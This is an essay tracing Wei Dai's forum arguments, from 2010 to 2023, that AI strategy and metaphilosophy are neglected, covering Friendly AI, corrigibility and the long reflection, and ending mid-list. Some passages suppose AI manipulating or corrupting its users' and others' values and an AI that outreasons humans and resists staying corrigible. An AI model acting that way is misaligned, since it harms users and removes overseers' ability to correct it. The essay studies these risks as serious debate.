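# Wei Dai's argument that AI strategy and philosophy are neglected

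## 2010 to 2013: should anyone try to build a Friendly AI first?

Wei Dai argues that people who worry about advanced AI put too little effort into working out which path of AI development to aim for and how to solve the hard philosophical problems that arise along the way. He has claimed that this work is important and neglected and, less often, that it should come before technical alignment, meaning research on making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. He has made the case mostly in forum posts and comment threads, starting in 2010.

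Dai is a computer engineer who wrote Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and in 1998 proposed b-money, a digital currency that the bitcoin white paper later cited. He also owned a mailing list on speculative questions about probability and possible universes. In a message to its members titled *everything-list and the Singularity*, he wrote that he had been interested in the Singularity (the arrival of intelligence beyond the human level) since before the list existed, and that he now did most of his online discussion on the blog Less Wrong.

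Less Wrong was a community blog about human rationality. Its central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had founded the Singularity Institute, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In this circle, a "Friendly AI" meant a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. The Institute planned to build a Friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one. In 2025, Dai counted this race among Yudkowsky's harmful legacies to the field. The main rival plan, intelligence amplification, was to make people smarter first, through embryo selection, drugs or brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software), and leave building superintelligence to them.

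### Finish philosophy, or automate it

Dai's first post on the subject, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), opens with the claim that to create a Friendly AI, humans apparently have to solve either most of the open problems in philosophy or metaphilosophy itself. Solving metaphilosophy means understanding what philosophy is and how people do it, well enough to program an AI to do it. Humans have a few decades to do either. Dai was not optimistic, but thought metaphilosophy slightly easier, or at least less studied.

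Dai argued against building something very intelligent and leaving it to figure out philosophy, because a mind can be highly intelligent and still unable to do philosophy. His example was an agent that starts with fixed probabilities over hypotheses (its prior), revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected value. If its prior is the "universal prior" of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, every hypothesis is a computer program. A program *l* bits long gets a weight of about $2^{-l}$, so shorter programs start out more likely. Anything that no program can compute starts at zero, and it stays there whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence.

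Dai had illustrated this years before in an email, *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). In it, aliens arrive with black boxes that they claim solve the halting problem. They say a box can tell whether any given program will ever stop running. (Alan Turing proved that no computer program can do this in general.) The aliens give away one sample, which answers one query an hour, and offer to sell more at a reasonable price. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no fault, and people get ready to buy. But the AI that guards Earth against interstellar fraud uses the universal prior, which assigns halting oracles probability zero. It therefore concludes that the sample was right by pure luck every time, and forbids the sale.

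Dai pointed out that a prior built on a more powerful kind of computer has the same problem, since it assigns zero probability to the next more powerful machine. He had also tried measuring an object's complexity by its shortest description in the language of set theory, but that prior assigns zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every set-theoretic statement. He left open whether the right formalism was still missing or human intuition was wrong.

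Yudkowsky gave a good answer in the 2009 thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He said Solomonoff's prior need not be read as a claim that the universe is computable. It is a mixture of all computable ways of predicting, so it already includes whatever a computable human might think about oracles. If a rival predictor *q* has weight *w* in the mixture *M*, then $M(x) \ge w\,q(x)$ for any data *x*, so the mixture's logarithmic score never trails *q*'s by more than $\log(1/w)$, however much data there is. Dai had proposed a contest in which a being with an uncomputable computer always picks the symbol to which the mixture gives the lower probability. The rule "always guess 0" would then beat the mixture by an unlimited number of correct guesses. Yudkowsky expected the mixture's predictions to approach 50 percent, so that it would lose only a finite amount on the logarithmic score.

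Dai conceded that much, but argued that people can hold beliefs about numbers they can write down but not compute. The "busy beaver" numbers, written BB(n), grow faster than any computable function. Someone might think an event has probability 1/BB(100) and pays BB(101), and sensibly bet on it without knowing either number. So he saw no reason to stop looking for something better than Solomonoff's prior.

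The 2010 example is weaker than it first looks. One commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* described a box that recognizes only those halting programs whose halting has a proof below some absurdly large length. Such a box is computable, so the universal prior gives it a probability above zero, and nobody could tell it from the real thing. The fraud-prevention AI would therefore not have to attribute the sample's record to luck; it could conclude that the aliens were selling a superb imitation. A narrower version of Dai's point still holds. The agent cannot notice that its whole space of hypotheses leaves something out, whereas Dai and his correspondents were noticing such gaps in their own formal models.

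His second example was that such an agent cannot recognize when Bayesian updating is the wrong thing to do. A commenter supplied the standard case, "counterfactual mugging", in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100; on heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that updates on seeing tails refuses to pay, because paying would then only lose it $100. The predictor expects this refusal, so the agent gets nothing on heads either.

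If agents can be this intelligent and still be unable to do philosophy, it is odd that humans can do it, since evolution did not select for it. Dai offered three explanations without choosing among them: nearly all minds have the ability and these agents are rare exceptions, the ability was a side effect of selection for something else, or humans were lucky. The answer matters because, if the first explanation is right, an AI would probably pick up philosophy by itself. Commenters mostly denied that there was anything puzzling to explain. One said that natural selection favored people who could win political arguments, which would explain why humans are mediocre philosophers. Another parodied the post by replacing philosophy with astronomy and asking why evolution had prepared humans to look at galaxies.

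The post also contains Dai's first claim of neglect, that the number of people who have thought seriously about metaphilosophy is "probably tiny", so there may be easy discoveries to make. A commenter pointed out that an academic journal called *Metaphilosophy* had existed for forty years. This weakens the claim as worded, but it matters less to the claim Dai needed, which was that few people had studied philosophy with a view to programming it.

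### Which way to nudge the future

In 2011 Dai turned from philosophy to strategy with his post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*. He began by saying he was surprised that a community that talked so much about "being strategic" had hardly discussed its most basic question, which was in what direction it should "nudge the future" to get a good Singularity. He chose this wording carefully because Yudkowsky tended to ask what quest one should embark on to save the world, and Dai worried that talk of quests engages the part of the mind that shows off rather than the part that plans.

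He assumed that humanity will eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, whether built from scratch or developed from improved human minds. Without one, he thought, an unfriendly superintelligence would eventually appear or civilization would collapse, since a world with nothing smarter than present-day humans seemed unlikely to last for billions of years. He argued that whether to pursue AI or intelligence amplification first depends on how hard Friendly AI is. If it takes at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there is no point in starting with AI.

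Nobody knew how hard it would be to build a Friendly AI, and there were no good formal tools for finding out. Dai suggested that people train their intuitions on the history of AI and philosophy, but admitted that this would not reconcile their very different intuitions. His own intuition was that unenhanced humans had a low chance of building a Friendly AI even with unlimited money, and a high chance of building or helping to build an unfriendly one by accident.

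Dai argued that humans may not be smart enough to build a Friendly AI. There must be some minimum intelligence below which the chance of success is negligible, and humans seem "just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly superintelligence. Since Friendly AI is the harder task, it would be surprising if it required no more intelligence than that. If it does require more, humans probably fall below the minimum.

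Dai also thought it safe to assume that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI follows an inverted U as the builders' intelligence increases. Presumably the least intelligent teams can't build an AI at all and the most intelligent know how to avoid the accident, so the risk is highest in between. This assumption is slightly at odds with his remedy of amplifying human intelligence. If humans are only just able to build an unfriendly AI, they are on the rising side of the curve, so making them somewhat smarter makes an accident more likely, and amplification helps only if it takes them past the peak.

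Dai proposed a large jump in human intelligence. He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann (an IQ of 180 or more), while trying to hold back all significant AI efforts until those children had grown up and become researchers. Other options for raising intelligence were drugs, neurosurgery and brain emulation. He thought this approach was more likely to go well than building AI first, and that failure would be less bad because human values would still at least partly shape what came after.

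The proposal depends mainly on delaying AI. A child conceived in 2012 turns twenty in 2032, and the post gives no method for delaying AI that long. Dai granted that his strategies had "social/PR" problems, but replied that every approach had similar ones.

### The case for AI first, and the replies

Hardly anyone in the comments defended the Institute's plan outright, which puzzled Dai. He reported that Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a draft arguing for amplification first, and that most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. Shovelain had picked those readers himself, so their agreement is weak evidence of wider opinion. So Dai found the opposing case himself, in Yudkowsky's paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

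Yudkowsky argued there that holding off from Friendly AI work until humans had been enhanced would help in only a small range of cases and would be useless or harmful in a large range. If AI is much harder than enhancing humans, the enhanced humans will arrive first anyway, and working on Friendly AI in the meantime will have done "no harm". If AI is easier, in the way that building a 747 is easier than inflating a bird to the size of one, waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal. Yudkowsky added that enhancement has safety problems of its own, and that he was not very confident in any of this. He said he might "switch jobs" if a safer and easier technique turned up that was also powerful enough.

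Dai replied with a case in which trying to build a Friendly AI does harm. Suppose an unfriendly AI is about as hard to build as enhanced humans, while a Friendly AI is much harder than both. Then people who attempt a Friendly AI take resources away from enhancing humans, and in other ways help unfriendly AI win a close race. Yudkowsky's asymmetry requires that Friendly AI work does no harm when it fails, and elsewhere in the thread Dai gave reasons to think it can: the work spurs competitive people to build their own AI, ideas and code leak to builders who care less about safety, the team itself may blunder, and it is hard to campaign against AI while building one. Dai's point is correct as far as it goes, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had evidence on how often the race would be close.

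A commenter objected that smarter humans would come too late, because if humans can build an unfriendly AI, economic and political forces will lead them to do so within a few decades. Dai answered that a Friendly AI would probably come too late as well. It is by definition at least as hard to build as an unfriendly one, whereas the difficulty of making smarter humans has no logical connection to the difficulty of building either. He concluded that amplifying human intelligence was more likely than Friendly AI to succeed in time. But without that connection, amplification could be far quicker or far slower than building an unfriendly AI, and the years it takes children to grow up suggest it would be slower.

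A commenter raised a different objection to the threshold argument, that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. Humans invented windmills and later space shuttles without becoming any smarter. Another commenter counted probability theory, utility theory and formal theories of causality among the advances of the last five hundred years, and could not believe that five more centuries would leave humans "just barely" capable. Dai said he meant a hundred years at most, since after that brain emulation or enhanced humans would arrive anyway. He also asked whether a species might be intelligent enough to invent windmills, which take some mechanical sense plus trial and error, but get stuck before the mathematics that shuttles need. His critic thought such a species would get there slowly, if its civilization held together. Over a hundred years the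 two views differ little in practice, because a task that takes too long is effectively out of reach. The threshold argument then reduces to the claim that a Friendly AI takes longer to build than an unfriendly one.

Dai thought smarter people would be less tempted to race. The extra difficulty of making an AI Friendly would seem smaller to them, so they would have less to gain from skipping it, and the danger would be more obvious. Someone else in the thread asked for evidence that von Neumanns would narrow the gap at all, and suggested that Dai overrated intelligence. Dai replied that if even they could not attempt a Friendly AI at acceptable risk, they would probably realize it and look for a more indirect route, such as first creating a still more capable group. Another commenter objected that getting brilliant people to work on reducing AI risk is an alignment problem of its own, since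 they might decide to speed AI up or do nothing. This seems to me the weakest part of Dai's plan, because people can see a danger clearly and still choose not to spend their careers on it.

In the same thread, Dai suggested that people who want to do Friendly AI research could avoid "dual-use" topics, which would help equally with building an unfriendly AI. Metaethics (the study of what moral claims are about) and metaphilosophy seemed safe to him. Logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements) seemed dual use, as did decision theory to a lesser extent, though Dai had written a series of posts on it. He thought dual-use results could not be kept secret for long. This gave him a strategic reason to favor philosophy, since it was unlikely to make things worse as well as being necessary.

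Others accepted the risk and drew the opposite conclusion. In a related exchange, one commenter put the chance that humanity never solves Friendly AI at about 95 percent if people research it before brain emulation arrives, and 97 percent if they don't. Dai could not see why anyone would push open research for so small a gain. Vladimir Nesov, a Less Wrong regular, agreed that the chance of success was tiny but replied that he wanted to raise it, and that its size did not matter as long as the work did so. Both percentages were guesses, and with only two points between them, the research could easily make failure more likely instead of less.

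### Strategy that stayed in people's heads

In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, quoted Dai's question at the start of a new series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The introduction lists about two dozen questions, including how hard it would be to stabilize the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly, and how valuable strategy is compared with direct progress. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went through the list in the comments. He wrote that stabilizing the world would be "very" difficult and that there should possibly be more strategy work at that point.

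Armstrong doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI in time, and wanted to explore "oracle" AI, a system confined to answering questions. Dai objected that it would be easy to get from an oracle to an unfriendly AI but hard to get to a Friendly one, because somebody would still have to solve ethics. Armstrong replied that he only wanted to steer projects that would otherwise build something worse, not to promote oracles. Dai asked what good that would do if unfriendly AIs followed as soon as knowledge of how to build oracles had spread. Armstrong hoped there would be time in between for people to experiment and start to take the danger seriously.

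Four more installments of the series had appeared by April 7, 2012, and then it stopped for almost eighteen months. The Institute also faced outside criticism that year. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He quoted one of Dai's comments about how confident a small team working in secret could ever be that its design was right.

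Dai asked Muehlhauser why neither the Institute nor Less Wrong had produced any good strategists. Muehlhauser agreed that strategy was "bogged down". Much of it existed as "scribbled notes and half-finished models", and two of the Institute's most knowledgeable strategists were unavailable because one was launching a new organization and the other was on unpaid leave. He also said that strategists were harder to recruit than mathematicians. When the Institute called for mathematicians, a few came and soon showed whether they were useful. A call for strategists would bring a flood of people who had thought about the matter for a month, and it took 500 pages of reading and months of conversation to find out whether one of them was any good.

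More fundamentally, Dai doubted the method, because the considerations differ so much in kind that people could weigh them against each other only by intuition, which he thought especially unreliable here. He thought it could take several years just to work out the upper limit on a secret team's confidence, yet Muehlhauser hoped to have a fairly comprehensive wiki on AI risk within two. Muehlhauser answered that the recommendations would be provisional and would favor steps that also provided information about how hard the problem was.

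When they returned to the subject in 2013, Muehlhauser had the impression that Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and perhaps others had already considered most of the ideas in Dai's strategy posts. He said people at the Institute's own meetings kept discussing arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that nobody had written down. Dai called this crazy. He argued that if two or three people do all the deep thinking in private, others cannot check it, so it is a poor guide even for the Institute. He also thought newcomers needed to catch up only with what was public before contributing.

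Muehlhauser did not really disagree, but he said he had tried many ways of getting the material out and that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. Their time also had other uses. For example, new donors and workshop participants most often said they had found the Institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Muehlhauser also argued that mathematical research gets academic attention more easily than strategy does. Dai did not see this as a reason to prefer it, because published mathematics would attract people who cared only about the technical puzzles. If the Institute later decided that nobody should attempt a Friendly AI, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

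This is stronger evidence of neglect than anything in Dai's own posts, because it comes from the man who ran the organization. But it shows neglect only of *public* strategy work. A handful of people had clearly been thinking hard about strategy, and Bostrom was writing a book on it. Muehlhauser decided to lower his standards and promised to post some "quick and dirty" thoughts within days. They appeared on September 27, 2013 as the next part of the stalled series, titled *Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI*.

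## 2018 and early 2019: why a good outcome may depend on hard philosophy

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* Dai saw two ways to get the philosophy right, but by February 2019 he had five, which he listed in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. This short post began as a comment on someone else's list of arguments for AI safety. The list had left out Dai's argument, though he had been pushing it since the early days, "apparently not very successfully".

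The argument assumes that everything else goes well with the AI, and it has three premises:

1. A good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard.
2. People have thought of only five ways for a world with advanced AI to get there.
3. Something is likely to go wrong on each of the five, because human judgment is unreliable, developers compete and people find it hard to coordinate.

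Dai concluded that a good outcome is a smaller target than it would otherwise appear. His post gives the obstacles only in general terms, but his other writing from these months shows how they apply to each route:

- Humans solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers. People have worked on some of these problems for thousands of years without settling them.
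- Humans solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Nobody is close to such an understanding.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans. It may learn an imitation that goes wrong in ways nobody can detect.
- Everybody agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before space colonization, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy with help from AI. This is the "long reflection", which Dai had picked up from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. All the competing powers would have to hold back the whole time. Dai thought that even the minimum was probably a century, which is about as hard to arrange.
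- Developers make AI "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction and stays under the control of its users or overseers. Some users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. Too few users may care, ignorance may cause a disaster in the meantime, or the AIs may damage their users' values.

The last two routes came from other people and made Dai slightly more optimistic. Any one route would be enough, so showing that each is hard does not show that all of them are likely to fail. If each of the five had an independent one-in-five chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about two in three ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$). The conclusion therefore depends on obstacles that several routes share. One is competition, which makes a long reflection harder to keep up and pushes companies to give users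 whatever they ask for.

A commenter called Shmi doubted that the list was complete. Outside a mathematical proof, Shmi wrote, a claim that there are only so many ways to do something is usually an argument "from lack of imagination". Shmi gave the example of Soviet physicists, who rejected a family of theories for years because of a seemingly unavoidable mathematical flaw. One of those theories, quantum electrodynamics, became the most precise in physics, though it is still mathematically inconsistent. Alignment might likewise make adequate progress while its philosophical problems remain unsolved.

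Dai answered that he had listed only the ways he and others had come up with. He said that if people search for a long time and every plausible approach looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed that it was an indicator. The second premise still holds as a report of what people had found by 2019. The physics example challenges the first premise more, but physicists could confirm by experiment that their inconsistent theory worked.

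Another commenter proposed a sixth route, in which progress in AI makes the philosophy easier, as Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made cooperation easier to study. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that work like this had only made existing ideas apparent to more people.

### How much philosophy a good future needs

William Saunders, who later worked on OpenAI's alignment team, questioned the first premise. He suggested that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, even if the full answers needed for an optimal one are very hard or impossible to find.

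Dai had argued elsewhere that the largest stakes may lie in influencing universes bigger or richer than this one. If that is impossible or not worth doing, humanity loses nothing by never working out how. Dai granted a significant chance that humanity "could just get lucky" in this way, but he did not want to rely on luck when the aim was to minimize existential risk.

Saunders pictured human descendants living happy lives, which he would call pretty good even if they missed the opportunities Dai had in mind. He agreed that people should put more effort into philosophy because a lot of value was at risk, but he did not think efforts to reach a pretty good future were doomed without that effort. This disagreement matters little if Dai is arguing only that the work is important, though it would matter a great deal to a claim that philosophy must come before technical alignment.

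Dai replied that AI might corrupt people's values, which would threaten the modest future as well. More philosophical progress was one of the few ways he saw to prevent that.

### How a helpful AI could corrupt its users' values

Dai had described this danger in two December 2018 posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data. Dai thought human values probably have the same weakness, making sense in familiar situations but producing more or less random answers far outside them.

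An AI that faithfully serves its users can take them into such situations by accident. It may give them power faster than their moral judgment develops, or design games and social media that they can't put down. When asked for moral advice, it may give arguments that are very persuasive but wrong. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarized the two posts in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research. His example was a world in which everyone is always on recreational drugs that have no side effects. People there would be unlikely to check whether they had really wanted this.

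Dai also expected people to corrupt each other's values on purpose. If many AIs serve different owners, each owner can gain by using an AI to change what other people want. The attacker's AI can easily measure whether the target has started to act on the new values. The defender's AI has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. A person could cut off all outside contact, but would then stop learning from others. That loss is greater for someone who is still unsure what is right than for someone with simple, settled values, so the contest favors people whose values are already settled.

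Dai's remedy was for AI to learn its goals from idealized humans, who live in a safe, familiar environment with their basic needs met. What real people want would usually be good evidence of what the idealized humans want. If the two differed, the AI would ignore the real people's "corrupted" values.

Shah agreed that the problems were real and neglected but disagreed about the solutions. In many circumstances he would trust real humans "with skin in the game" over idealized ones who reason about those circumstances from afar. He hoped instead to train the people who supervise AI not to have these weaknesses. He also asked why Dai singled out value corruption. He thought competing superintelligent AIs could do many kinds of harm even if each was aligned with its owner, much as countries with nuclear weapons can today.

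Dai's argument relies on an analogy between human values and machine learning, and he had no measure of how far people can move from familiar conditions before their values stop making sense. But if the analogy holds, it answers Saunders, because people whose values have gone wrong might throw away even a pretty good future.

### What philosophy is, and how much of it a machine could learn

On the day he posted the five routes, Dai also published *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), in which he tried to describe what a machine would have to learn. He started from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering, such as whether insects deserve moral concern. A person can sometimes notice that such a question is unfamiliar and feel confused, whereas a machine learning system would extrapolate more or less at random.

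Dai thought philosophy might be a method for solving any problem, but a "painfully slow" one, so it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. People used philosophy to work out how science should proceed, and they now settle individual scientific questions without it. Metaphilosophy would likewise work out how to answer philosophical questions.

One commenter thought that an ordinary Bayesian agent could have this kind of confusion. After seeing a thousand heads in a row, the agent is nearly certain that a coin always lands heads. A single tail makes it less certain, and it goes back to exploring. This describes surprise well when the true answer is among the hypotheses the agent started with, but it does not cover the harder case from 2010, in which the true answer is missing.

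Another commenter said that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out manageable pieces for the sciences to work on, but terrible at finding answers. If so, philosophy is not a general problem solver, but the questions that no science has taken over would also be even harder to answer in time, making Dai's practical problem worse.

Dai compared philosophy to a machine described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. A traditional Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's "General Turing Machine" can run forever and edit what it has already written. It solves a problem if it reaches the correct answer after finitely many edits and then never changes it.

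Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can. Given any program, it writes "never stops" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops". Its final answer is always right, but someone who checks after a year and sees "never stops" can't tell whether that answer is final, because the program might stop tomorrow. Similarly, philosophers may already have the right answer without knowing whether the next argument will overturn it. Perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument can settle a philosophical dispute the way a proof settles a mathematical one.

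Dai wrote that if such a machine were the only means of solving some very important problems, its owners would try to work out its design and make copies. If they could not, they would put "layers and layers of protection" around it. For philosophy, protection means stopping technological progress while people think, or having AI take its goals from simulated people in a safe environment. These correspond to the long reflection and the idealized humans.

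The alternative is to train a machine learning system to imitate the original from its observable behavior. Dai saw this as difficult because some of what drives the behavior can't be observed, and because without understanding the original, nobody can know whether the copy will eventually settle on different answers.

He divided philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and what they hear changes a hidden state of mind that affects how they do both later. For example, a philosopher who has spent a year on puzzles about personal identity may judge an old argument about death differently without being able to write down what changed.

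Evaluation looks like the easy part for machine learning. Developers could train a system to predict how people rate arguments, then have a computer search for the arguments with the highest predicted rating. Dai thought this had some chance of working out well, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident in it, because it leaves out the other two parts. He thought there was too little data to learn how people come up with new ideas, and the hidden state cannot be observed.

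The shortage of data now seems a weaker obstacle. Dai wrote in the month OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. Its successors can produce as many philosophical arguments as anyone wants, and by 2026 people were proposing ways to build AIs that do philosophy. The objection about the hidden state still applies, because even a large body of published arguments records only what philosophers wrote, not how their judgment changed along the way.

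One reader suggested a way to test the imitation. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophy and compare them with each other and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. If the models continued to agree as they improved, people could act on conclusions that most of them found acceptable. Dai answered that the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, because nobody yet knows they exist. He considered the approach much riskier than understanding philosophy properly, or than giving a group of the best thinkers a safe place and no deadline. Models trained on the same human writings would also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

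### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Shah challenged the third premise in a draft of his newsletter comments, which he posted under Dai's post. He was most optimistic that the corrigible route would "just work", meaning that developers would solve alignment and enough overseers would care about philosophical questions to get them answered. He added that he was very uncertain, and that this seemed to be a question about humans rather than AI.

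Dai replied that overseers who care are not enough, because AI might still corrupt their values. He had not seen a plausible solution to either accidental or deliberate corruption that avoided hard philosophy. Shah thought deliberate corruption was mainly a problem of incentives, which strategy and policy work could address. He relied on caution to deal with accidental corruption, since overseers who worried about their values drifting would tell the AI so, and a corrigible AI would take care.

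Dai had several objections to this. AI companies compete, so their systems will probably obey end users, who would then have to be cautious as well. If the systems obey overseers instead, those overseers hold tremendous power, which itself corrupts people. People can also want to be cautious but not know how. Finally, an AI that is unsure what its overseer wants has to ask, and asking may change the overseer's values.

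Shah agreed that power was dangerous, but hoped overseers would hold most of it anyway and wider governance would stop users from seriously harming others. He suggested that the AI could hold back questions that might corrupt someone until it and the overseer had worked out a theory of value corruption. He also thought several of these problems had little to do with AI, and that even if they were reasons to think humanity might be doomed, it did not follow that people should work on them now.

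When Shah asked whether the same objections applied to the first three routes, Dai said no, because an AI that understood philosophy, or took its goals from idealized humans, could later undo the damage to its users' values. Shah replied that the overseer and a corrigible AI could work together on metaphilosophy or the idealized humans, and that having the AI would only make this easier.

This was Shah's best argument, since it makes technical alignment the natural first step. Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if humans have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't help much either, especially compared with how much it will speed up technology. He also wanted to give the idealized humans a head start, because any corruption before the switch would probably be permanent. In a later post, *A Conflict Between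 AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, he raised the further difficulty that an AI better at philosophy than humans may find it hard to justify staying corrigible to them.

In the 2019 thread, however, he said he was "not against people working on corrigibility" if they found it promising or were especially suited to it. He mainly objected to endorsements strong enough to discourage people from looking into the other routes. So he was claiming here that the philosophical work is important and neglected, not that it should come first.

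Shah pointed out that Dai's reply could mean two things. Metaphilosophy might be too hard for AI to help with, but that would be true whether or not people start now. Or AI might be unable to help because people had not started, but Shah saw no argument for this. Dai came closest to giving one near the end of the thread, when he asked how people who had not solved metaphilosophy would know whether an AI was helping them or pushing them "off the rails". On this view, early work matters because it lets humans check the AI's philosophy. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that the work has to be finished before human-level AI arrives.

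They then turned to whether AI would speed up technology more than philosophy. Shah noted that technology already advances faster, so what matters is whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it would have anyway. He thought AI might even narrow the gap, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy, which may leave more room for improvement. But he called his intuitions on this "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

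Dai expected the gap to widen. He thought the obvious way to use machine learning for philosophy was risky and nobody had proposed a better one, so people would have to accept either the risk or slower philosophy. He also expected AI companies to put more money into technical ability, because customers want it more. Shah answered that real-world experiments produce little data, while a lot of philosophical writing is free on the internet. He expected AI to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because the process of developing it would resemble the one that produced humans.

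Dai guessed that there were at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones. More importantly, engineers can check their results against experiments and simulations, while philosophers have nothing comparable. Developers can therefore push AI much harder on technology before it goes wrong. Dai admitted that AI might pick up philosophical ability the way humans did, for reasons nobody understands, but thought it "pretty risky" to rely on that. Shah called Dai's argument strong, but thought the lack of a ground truth was a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy, not necessarily for expecting the gap to widen.

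Neither of them had evidence that could settle the question, and both said so in places. The exchange supports only a weaker version of the third premise than the one Dai stated. He showed that the corrigible route could fail in several ways that nobody knew how to rule out, but not that it was likely to fail.

That changed what Shah published in the February issue of the Alignment Newsletter. He dropped the statement that corrigible AI would "just work". He now leaned toward the view that people would solve the philosophical problems in the natural course of things, before they did anything too extreme or corrupted their values irreversibly, though he was still very uncertain. He kept almost unchanged a sentence from his draft saying that almost no one was working on the problem.

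## August 2019 to November 2025: why few people took up the problems

Shah wrote in 2019 that almost no one was working on the problem, and Dai kept asking why for the next six years. His first guess was that philosophers did not know there was anything for them to do. In August 2019, Dai asked MacAskill a question during a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can, and followed it with a list of philosophical problems that had come up in his thinking about AI alignment. He then posted the list on the Alignment Forum as *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019).

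### A list for philosophers

Some of the problems are in decision theory, and some are in ethics on a cosmic scale, such as whether people or their AI should care much more about a universe that can do far more computation. Others concern who should get the benefits of AI, whether people who lived in the past have a claim to any, and how an AI should combine the preferences of several users. Dai also included his old questions about what makes philosophical reasoning correct and how to program it.

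Dai called one item "metaethical policing". He wanted philosophers to find hidden metaethical assumptions in AI proposals, work out what a design would do if they were false, and encourage designs that turn out well whichever metaethical theory is true. For example, a proposal that an AI should do whatever its users would want after long reflection assumes that what is right depends on what people would want. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants, the AI could carry out the plan perfectly and still do wrong. If there are no such facts, and people would reach different conclusions depending on what they read first, the proposal gives no single answer. Dai thought alignment researchers were generally careful not to trust their own moral theories too much, but not always as careful about metaethics.

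Another item is whether the future needs "metaphilosophical paternalism". If everyone got a fair share of what AI produces and used it according to their own philosophical views, someone who wrongly concluded that simulated minds cannot suffer might fill a share of the universe with miserable ones. To prevent this, somebody would have to overrule people's conclusions and would need to know which philosophical reasoning is sound, which is again a question of metaphilosophy.

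One commenter agreed that philosophers could make important contributions, but offered a list "almost entirely disjoint" from Dai's. It had three main items:

- Clarify what agency and goal-directed behavior are, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people often predict a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent.
- Lay out the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous as rigorously as possible.
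- Examine whether people can really break hard thinking into small pieces, as some proposals for supervising AI assume.

The lists overlapped more than the commenter first thought. Dai agreed with the item about breaking up hard thinking, and said that a rigorous case that AI is dangerous would include several of his own problems, such as whether AI will speed up technology more than philosophy. He saw little left to do on agency, since economists already define a rational agent by a utility function and find the definition useful. The commenter found that definition unhelpful but was happy for philosophers to pursue everything on Dai's list, and the two disagreed mainly about what should come first.

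Another commenter doubted that anyone could answer many of the items. The commenter thought philosophers had finished with metaphilosophy and with normativity (what it means that someone *ought* to do something), having learned that no satisfying answer exists, and wrote that asking people to mine exhausted questions "leads to sad miners". The commenter was more hopeful about decision theory, where a general solution looks unlikely but work on particular parts pays off. This objection relies on bold philosophical claims, including that no ethical theory could ever be rigorous enough to count as correct. It also doesn't help developers who build an AI for many users. They will combine those users' preferences somehow, and a bad method can do damage even if no method is uniquely correct.

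### Why almost nobody joined

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why virtually nobody, philosopher or not, shared his interest in metaphilosophy, even as other areas of AI safety attracted money and talent. He described how his interests had moved from science, at age 10, to the philosophy of science, then probability, decision theory and, at 35, metaphilosophy. Each seemed to him the obvious next step, but each time something like 90 to 99 percent of the people who had shared his interests did not follow. At 45 he was not making much progress alone. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned the subject.

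His own figures explain part of this. If each of four steps loses 90 percent of people, one in ten thousand completes the journey. But people who worry about AI have a more direct reason to arrive at the same place, and Dai had asked some of them in private. He described four, without names:

- Person A expects the first human-level AI to gain a big lead. If it is aligned, it can quickly turn people into software and leave the philosophical questions to them.
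- Person B has an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and is pretty sure it will work, but is too busy to publish it.
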